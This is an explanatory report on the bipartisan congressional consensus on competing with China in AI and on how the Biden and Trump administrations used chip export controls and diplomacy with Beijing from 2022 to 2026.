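# Washington's bipartisan consensus on China and how AI companies repositioned themselves in 2024

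## What did Congress agree on about China and AI in 2024?

By 2024, most Republicans and most Democrats in Congress agreed that the United States had to out-compete China in advanced technology, and they considered artificial intelligence (AI) one of the most important of these technologies. This agreement is known as the bipartisan consensus on China. Members agreed far more on the goal than on the methods, and they still fought over subsidies, the treatment of scientists of Chinese descent, whether companies may give their AI models away, and how much to regulate AI at home.

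In 2024, the companies building the most capable AI systems were hiring in Washington and telling officials that democracies must reach advanced AI before autocracies do, an argument this report calls "race rhetoric". The companies may have believed it all along. They may also have changed what they said because their listeners or the people in power had changed, even though the facts had not. Judging this requires knowing what their audience already thought, and votes, bills and committee reports provide a fairly good record of Congress's views.

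A China hawk sees China mainly as a strategic adversary and favours restricting its access to American technology, capital and markets. Hawks sit in both parties. WTTL's *AI export control legislation proposed*, a trade newsletter article, called the members behind a 2024 bill on exporting AI models "House China Hawks", and LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists eight Republicans and four Democrats as the bill's sponsors. A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose models; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the main American examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it, used a very demanding definition in its 2024 annual report, which its *Two Loops* (2026) repeats: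 such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". In November 2024 the commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI.

### How engagement gave way to rivalry

For decades, American governments of both parties pursued engagement, the policy of drawing China into world trade and institutions in the hope that it would become more cooperative. That hope faded slowly at first, then quite quickly. In July 2017 China published its New Generation AI Development Plan, and that December the first Trump administration's National Security Strategy described China as a rival seeking to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, and the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against espionage in universities and companies. The two governments did not necessarily have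 the same goals for AI. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services rather than pursue AGI.

The Biden administration changed the tone of China policy but kept its direction. In 2022 Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories and research in the United States, and the Commerce Department tightened export controls, which ban or require a licence for the sale of goods (here mainly AI chips and the tools for making them) to named countries or firms. In January 2023 Kevin McCarthy, the new Republican Speaker of the House, argued against engagement with China. "We spent decades passing policies that welcomed China into the global system," he said, adding that China had exported oppression and aggression in return, as Roll Call's *House finds bipartisan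 agreement on a China focused committee* (2023) reported. That August, Biden ordered new limits on American investment in Chinese technology. By then both parties had held the White House during the turn away from engagement, and neither had tried to reverse it.

### The Select Committee and the TikTok law

McCarthy was speaking in favour of a new House panel on competition with China, known for short as the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. An earlier attempt had failed when talks between the parties broke down, and Republicans then set up a China Task Force by themselves, according to Edelman Global Advisory's *House Creates Select Committee on China with a Bipartisan, 365-65 Vote*. This time 146 Democrats joined all the Republicans in voting for the panel. Zengerle (2023), in *New U.S. House creates committee focused on competing with China*, reported that the 65 opponents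 were all Democrats, some of whom distrusted a panel under Republican control.

Democrats who voted yes worried instead about civil liberties. Mike Thompson of California wanted the American economy to outcompete China, but he warned in *Thompson Votes to Create Select Committee on Competition* (2023) that the committee must not "traffic in xenophobia". Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, promised serious cooperation on much the same condition. So the largest early vote for the consensus already came with this reservation, which returned in nearly every China vote of 2024 that split the Democrats.

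The select committee can investigate and recommend but cannot send bills to the floor, though its leaders can still introduce bills as ordinary members. In March 2024 the Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Beijing-based parent, to sell the video app or face a nationwide ban. The House passed it on 13 March by 352 to 65. Free Speech Project's *U.S. House of Representatives passes a bill threatening a ban of TikTok* reports that 197 Republicans and 155 Democrats voted in favour, while 15 Republicans and 50 Democrats voted against. Lawmakers argued that Beijing could demand Americans' data from the company. TikTok denied being a government tool and pointed to the lack of concrete evidence.

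Even the leaders of the intelligence committees disagreed about the TikTok bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, voted no, while the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Marco Rubio, endorsed it in a joint statement, according to Good Morning America's *House passes bill that would ban TikTok*. Congress folded a revised version into a foreign-aid package, which Biden signed in April 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the law the following January. Trump preferred a deal and repeatedly postponed enforcement, even though the law had passed with large majorities.

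### China Week

House leaders set aside a week in September 2024 for China bills. Morgan Lewis' *US House of Representatives Holds ‘China Week’* (2024) lists 25 measures, on subjects including home routers, drones, batteries, farmland and Hong Kong's trade offices. One of them, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology through the cloud.

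The House passed 17 of the 25 by voice vote, in which members call out aye or no and the clerk records no names. This suggests that nobody objected strongly enough to demand a count, but it is weak evidence of enthusiasm because members risk little in a voice vote. The eight recorded votes are more informative.

| Bill | What it would do | House vote | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong Economic and Trade Office Certification Act | Make the president decide each year whether Hong Kong's offices keep their privileges | 413–3 | 99% |
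| Countering the PRC Malign Influence Fund Authorization Act | Authorise $325 million a year against Chinese influence abroad | 351–36 | 91% |
| BIOSECURE Act | Keep federal money away from certain Chinese biotechnology firms | 306–81 (79 Democrats against) | 79% |
| Protecting American Agriculture from Foreign Adversaries Act | Bring the Agriculture Department into reviews of foreign land purchases | 269–149 | 64% |
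| DHS Restrictions on Confucius Institutes Act | Cut Homeland Security funds to universities with certain Chinese ties | 249–161 (36 Democrats in favour) | 61% |
| Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act | Revive the China Initiative under a new name | 237–180 (214 Republicans and 23 Democrats in favour) | 57% |
| End Chinese Dominance of Electric Vehicles in America Act | Deny a tax credit to cars with certain Chinese battery parts | 217–192 | 53% |
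| No WHO Pandemic Preparedness Treaty Without Senate Approval Act | Require Senate ratification of a pandemic agreement | 219–199 | 52% |

Most of the week's bills came up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. JD Supra's *Recapping China Week* notes that leaders brought up five bills under a special rule, which requires only a simple majority. The last five bills in the table all fell short of two-thirds, so the leadership evidently had a good idea of which bills lacked consensus. The Speaker of the House (2024) counted 28 pieces of legislation that week and claimed "broad bipartisan support" for 15 of them.

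The electric-vehicle bill is an example of a China bill that was also part of an older domestic dispute. It would have tightened a tax credit in the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's climate law, and 192 members voted no. A member could want to beat Chinese carmakers and still think American buyers and factories needed the credit.

The debate over reviving the China Initiative was angrier. Biden's Justice Department had dropped the programme's name because it created a perception of bias and frightened researchers. Jerry Nadler, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, told the House that the programme had treated anyone of Chinese descent in American higher education as a suspect. Judy Chu, another Democrat, called it "the new McCarthyism". Lance Gooden, the Republican sponsor, replied that the department's own review had found no case handled with prejudice. McKenzie (2024) reported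 in *House Pushes to Resurrect China Initiative* that the White House strongly opposed the revival and that most of the 23 Democrats who backed it held competitive seats. McKenzie also cited press reports that Republicans had bundled the week's bills together to look tougher than Democrats before the November election. The revival bill got no further in that Congress.

BIOSECURE's opponents accepted its aim. The bill barred federal agencies from buying from named Chinese biotechnology companies, contracting with firms that used those companies' equipment or services for government work, or letting grant money go to the named companies. A House committee had approved it 40–1, but 79 Democrats, including Jeffries, voted against it on the floor. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, who led the opposition, objected that Congress was punishing particular companies without first investigating them thoroughly.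 Axios' *China biotech crackdown divides House Dems* (2024) reported that the libertarian Republican senator Rand Paul made a similar complaint.

The BIOSECURE Act failed in 2024 partly because of objections over due process, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Trump signed a rewritten version into law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The new version no longer names five companies. The ban now covers firms that the Pentagon already lists as Chinese military companies and firms that an interagency process finds meet set criteria, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act becomes law limiting grants with biotechnology companies of concern* notes that existing contracts with newly listed firms get a five-year grace period.

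### AI models and research money

The boldest attempt of 2024 to put AI systems themselves under export control was the ENFORCE Act, introduced in May by Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports with both civilian and military uses, could stop a company from selling its best AI chips to China, but it had no clear authority over the models trained on those chips. According to the committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), a leading American company could therefore sell its most powerful AI system to China without applying for a licence. The bill would have allowed, but not required, the bureau to demand a licence for such sales. It would also have let the bureau control Americans' work with foreign laboratories, for instance by requiring security checks before an American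 company worked with a laboratory linked to the Chinese military.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act 43–3 on 22 May 2024. In remarks printed in the committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024), McCaul compared AI to the Manhattan Project, six months before the commission did, and said that the technology would determine whether America stayed the leading superpower or China eclipsed it. He also cited an "industry poll" in which 64 percent of respondents supported the bill's main provisions, but he did not identify the pollster or the questions, so the poll is weak evidence of public opinion. The full House never voted on the bill.

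The ENFORCE Act's hardest problem was open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A government cannot license every download the way it can license a sale to a known customer. McCaul assured the committee that the bill would not affect open-source models. Then, on 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's open-weight Llama models for military purposes. McCaul said that the Act was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands". His two statements are hard to reconcile, because a bill that exempted models like Llama would not have addressed the use Reuters reported.

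Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* assumed that the bill could in effect stop American developers from releasing open weights, and argued that this would damage the United States. It noted that China already had models that matched or beat many American ones, and that most countries could not afford to train their own and would build on whatever was free. On this view, restriction would lose the race that McCaul wanted to win. Both sides took the race for granted and disagreed only about how to win it.

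The Senate's main contribution was a proposal for AI funding. On 15 May 2024 the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published an AI "roadmap" with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, after months of closed-door forums with technology executives, civil rights leaders and researchers. The four senators asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development. Bloomberg's *Schumer’s AI Plan Urges Billions in Spending to Challenge China* (2024) described the aim as staying ahead of rivals like China. The senators wanted Congress to begin with "emergency" appropriations, and Ambrose (2024) saw the CHIPS and Science Act, which Schumer had helped to design, as the model for this.

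The senators were much vaguer about rules for AI. The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* called the 31 pages "light on calls for specific regulations", and the group left the writing of laws to the Senate's committees. Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024) found requests for a privacy law, transparency requirements and stronger barriers to foreign adversaries acquiring sensitive technology, but judged a comprehensive AI law unlikely in that Congress, and none passed. The roadmap was not a bill, so senators never voted on it and nobody had to oppose the spending on the record. Rivalry with China gave Democrats and Republicans a shared reason to fund research, but not a shared position on what to forbid.

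### What Congress has done since

The split over domestic regulation opened fully in 2025. The House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a strong form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that a handful of Republicans had turned against it because they feared deepfakes and lost jobs and did not want Washington to override the states. Many of these senators were as hawkish on China as anyone. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a draft bill of November 2026 from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would instead set federal minimum safeguards for powerful models and generally leave states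 free to enforce laws at least as protective.

Congress has found it easier to agree on construction. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, including data centres, and presented it as a way to compete with China. Its Democratic sponsors included Heinrich, who wrote the Senate roadmap with three others. Agreement was limited here too. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026) reported that Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called the measure a major rollback of environmental protection.

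McCaul had feared that American open-weight models would reach China, but by 2026 House Republicans feared Chinese models reaching American companies. In April that year the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee opened a joint inquiry into three companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Their report of 20 November found that Chinese models had spread because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and that the United States has no open-weight competitor at the same price and performance. The two chairmen drew a comparison with Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying those companies' network equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace it.

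*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August 2026, 60 percent of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text. OpenRouter is only one service, and firms that use a router to shop around for models probably care about price more than most, so the data may overstate how widely open-weight models are used across the economy. But the data may also understate it, because they miss every company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

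The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want a national open-weight initiative with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes. This initiative is industrial policy, closer to Schumer's roadmap than to a simple ban. Uren thought it was the best thing in the report but found the security case "a bit handwavy", because any AI system could carry a risk that ordinary tests cannot detect. CNAS (2026) had argued in August against both banning the models and ignoring them, and preferred direct action to weaken China's AI developers. The House Select Committee on China's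 *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) is presented as the work of the two chairmen, both Republicans, so it is weaker evidence of a consensus than a vote would be.

The votes in Congress have been on chips, where it has pushed against the White House. Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 processor to Chinese customers case by case. In 2025 Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, had tried to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips through the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House backing, and negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill.

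In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries. Only the Republicans Rich McCormick and Andy Barr voted against it. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had opposed the bill, and Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported anger among Trump's supporters, who saw it as an attack on the president's authority. On the day of that vote, the committee also voted 47–0 to commission a study of China's AI capabilities, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In April it voted 43–0 for a bill against foreign adversaries who extract the key features of closed American models, and 43–1 for one on the administration of export licences (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026).

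Lopsided committee votes did not turn bills into law. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, chip bills had stalled for more than a year until a scandal revived them. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned after admitting to affairs, one of them with a suspected Chinese spy. Beijing rejects the spying claim. Sponsors from both parties immediately pushed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The last committee chairman whose approval they needed, the Republican senator Tim Scott, gave it on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass the package.

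The AI Overwatch Act would now ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months, down from two years in the committee's January version. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. The Match Act would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling chip-making tools to China, and Washington would impose the controls itself if talks failed. Negotiators softened the bill so that toolmakers can apply for permission to service machines already in China. The Hindustan Times article argues that the Match Act is still ill-advised, because sales to China pay for the toolmakers' research and cutting them off would speed the development of China's own suppliers.

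The White House is closer to Congress on chip controls than the January fight suggested. Trump has said repeatedly that China should not have Blackwell chips, and officials added language to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese firms that rent computing power in overseas data centres. By mid-November they had engaged with lawmakers but had not endorsed the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A change of majority is also unlikely to loosen Congress's position. Democrats won the November elections, and Jeffries is poised to become Speaker on 3 January. He voted against BIOSECURE in 2024 but has promised to work to keep the chip restrictions in the final bill.

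## How did the White House act on competition with China, and where did it keep talking?

Congress turned little of its agreement on China and AI into law, but the president could act without new laws. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security write, tighten or withdraw rules on chip exports without a vote in Congress or prior public comment. So most of what the United States did about Chinese AI between 2022 and 2026 came from the administrations of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Both presidents restricted China's access to computing power while continuing to talk to Beijing, but they differed on whether the restrictions were open to negotiation.

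### How chip controls work

Controls on AI chips start from a measure of speed called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Exporters need a licence to ship a chip above the legal threshold to China, and their chances depend on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" officials refuse almost every application, while under case-by-case review they can approve the ones that meet their conditions.

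The Entity List names foreign companies and people that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to sell them controlled goods. Because it restricts particular buyers rather than products, companies can escape it by reorganising. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Huawei, which sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020 and reportedly moved some of its research teams to Honor. The government never listed Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers.

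The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods made abroad. If a factory in Taiwan uses American software or machines to make a chip, Washington can require a licence for that chip even if it never enters the United States. Almost every advanced chip factory depends on some American equipment, so the rule covers most of the world's production of advanced chips. The first Trump administration used it against Huawei in 2020, and the Biden administration applied it much more widely.

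### Three rounds of controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set a more ambitious goal for these tools. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in advanced chips, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

The first big set of controls came three weeks later, on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required licences for sending China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking machines, mostly under a presumption of denial. It created two new foreign direct product rules and widened an existing one for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Americans also needed a licence to help a Chinese factory produce advanced chips. The bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced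 Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* made an exception for multinationals' factories in China, whose applications would be reviewed case by case.

The bureau gave military and humanitarian reasons for the rule, saying China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons, guide autonomous military systems and watch its own citizens. But the rule applied to every Chinese company, including AI companies with no military customers. The bureau justified this by citing "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, which makes it hard for an exporter to know where a chip will end up.

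The 2022 threshold covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut the transfer rate to 400, which put its chips below the threshold, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in October 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. A data-centre chip now needed a licence at a TPP of 4,800, or at a TPP as low as 1,600 if its performance density was high enough, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition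 of Semiconductor Equipment*. The density test was meant to stop companies from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. The new rule also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP just under 2,400 but very fast memory, making it well suited to running AI models after training. Nvidia could sell it to China for the rest of Biden's term.

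On 2 December 2024 the bureau imposed new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor, and on more kinds of chip-making equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also expanded the foreign direct product rule, affecting South Korean memory makers operating in China, and added 140 names to the Entity List. The purpose, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI.

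These controls were severe, but milder than Sullivan's phrase implied. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies three aims behind all three rounds: cutting China off from the best AI chips, stopping it from making or finding substitutes, and protecting American companies' revenue by letting them keep selling China less advanced chips. A government that put the largest possible lead above everything else would not have left the H20 on sale. It would probably also have listed ChangXin Memory Technologies, which led China's work on high-bandwidth memory but could still buy American equipment.

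### The last measures of the Biden administration

Biden signed the National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election. It directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable AI models faster. Sullivan argued that the United States could build the best AI and still lose its advantage if a rival put the technology to military use sooner. The AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, became the companies' main point of contact for safety testing and had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The memorandum also made tracking foreign operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority. Protecting frontier AI companies' secrets was now part of the intelligence agencies' work, which gave the companies a new standing in Washington.

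Four days later the Treasury Department issued its rule on outbound investment, which took effect on 2 January 2025. Its legal basis was a national emergency that Biden had declared in August 2023 over the military technology of "countries of concern", as WITA's *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024) explains. The rule bans some American investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI, and requires investors to report others. For AI, the restrictions depend largely on how much computation went into training the model. Investors must report deals involving models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and the rule bans deals above 10²⁵.

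China is not short of money, so the Treasury based its case on the other things American investors bring: management advice, contacts, and a reputation that attracts more investors. The rule generally exempts publicly traded shares because someone who buys them, such as a pension fund buying Alibaba stock in New York, doesn't bring the company these benefits.

The AI diffusion rule, which the administration announced on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, was far broader. Its aim was to stop China from getting advanced chips and computing power through third countries. The Congressional Research Service describes three tiers:

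| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and 18 close partners | No licence needed |
| II | Most of the world | Limits on total computing power; approved data centres could import under a general authorisation |
| III | China, Russia, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial |

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed American models. The bureau thus claimed by regulation a power over AI models that the ENFORCE Act would have given it by statute. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would keep the best AI away from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Ned Finkle of Nvidia objected that the "anti-China" label disguised worldwide controls that would do nothing for American security. Jason Oxman, the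 head of a large technology trade group, asked the incoming administration to withdraw the rule.

### Geneva and Lima

The Biden administration also talked to China about AI, though not much. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on the subject, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls. At the meeting, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The same day, Biden announced 100 percent tariffs on Chinese electric cars and higher tariffs on Chinese chips. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

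Biden and Xi held their last meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans, not AI, must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was new for China and mattered because a mistake with nuclear weapons could be catastrophic for both countries. But it required little of either government, because the statement contained no means of verification and a framework issued with the October memorandum had already forbidden American agencies to take humans out of the president's nuclear decisions. The Commerce Department published the December export controls sixteen days after the meeting.

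Biden's officials evidently saw no contradiction between talking with China to reduce the risk of accidents and planning to keep cutting its access to chips. They never offered to ease the chip controls in return for safety commitments.

### Chip sales under Trump

Trump started by tightening export controls. In March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, and the next month it required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In May it stopped American makers of chip-design software from selling to China without a licence. But that month it also said it would not enforce the diffusion rule, after protests from industry and allies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

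The controls then became part of the trade talks. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. In July, the bureau lifted the software requirement after China agreed to resume those exports. In August, the bureau approved sales of the H20 and a similar chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and that the law bars the bureau from charging for export licences. Former officials objected that earlier administrations had refused to trade security controls for commercial concessions.

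The Affiliates Rule is perhaps the clearest example of such a trade. From 29 September 2025, it extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for one year that November, after trade negotiations with China, which fully reopened the loophole for companies owned by listed firms (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

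On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, with the government taking a 25 percent cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so Chinese buyers could now apply for chips with more than three times the TPP of the 2023 threshold.

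The conditions are strict on paper. An exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. At the same time, the government raised tariffs on chips of this class, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes. Because chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing, the government can collect its share as an import duty, which looks less like a tax on exports.

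In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them. Opponents reply that China's chipmakers cannot yet make enough good chips, and that American sales fill the gap. The bureau took almost exactly this view in 2022.

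Congress learned the scale of the approvals mainly because Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to release the licence records on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, some of them for companies the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). These four companies account for about 31 percent of the approved chips.

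That percentage overstates the military connection, because only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when the bureau gave its approvals. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* explains that the Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, quickly withdrew them, and put them back in June. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and got less than a tenth of that.

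The H200 decision gave China far less computing power than the number of approvals implies. By mid-May no H200 had reached any of the ten approved buyers, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports. Part of the delay came from Beijing, which also had to allow the purchases. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue, and then stopped shipping. The limits came from Beijing, the bureau's slow reviews and Nvidia, not from Congress.

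### Three summits and a rule on remote access

Trump met Xi three times in 2026 before the end of November. The Beijing summit in May ended without a signed document on AI. In Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. That agreement went a little further than Geneva. But Trump also told reporters that the United States was leading the AI race "by at least a year" and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

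Trump also said he preferred the term "super intelligence" because "artificial" sounds fake, and the White House said Xi had agreed to use it. Within two months the Commerce Department had adopted the term and was writing about "super intelligence (SI) chips".

The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The account did not mention chips. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group, quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thought China had won strategic room and an easing of the technology embargo while the United States had "gained nothing". That judgment would be too harsh if the incident channel proved useful in a crisis, but so far the channel is only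 an agreement to talk.

On the same day, a new American rule restricting China's access to chips took effect. It dealt with a gap the bureau had known about for years. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries' data centres. The bureau had asked for comments on cloud computing in October 2023, and the diffusion rule would have restricted such rentals, but Trump's officials dropped it. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

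According to the Morrison Foerster alert, a supplier needs a licence under the new rule if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this threshold equals about 750 H100s. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Advanced chips bound for the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the customer is American. The rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, but it revives one of that rule's main purposes.

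A court might strike down some or all of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier told companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to give itself authority over remote access. The bureau now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, but a company facing penalties for them could cite the bureau's earlier positions in its defense.

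The rule came more from a dispute within the cabinet than from a change of strategy. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion three times during the year while the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, stalled. Lutnick warned at an Oval Office meeting on 5 November that tighter limits could start a trade war, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. These accounts rest on anonymous officials, and a Commerce spokesperson denied one reported confrontation. But the department's own announcement supports the general picture. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually distances the department from its own rule, describing it as "written by and at the direction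 of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The timing also suggests that a scandal prompted the rule after years of warnings had failed to. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for not restricting Megaspeed and said that Trump had never wanted China to have chips better than the H100, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The second claim is hard to reconcile with Trump's announcement of H200 sales eleven months earlier.

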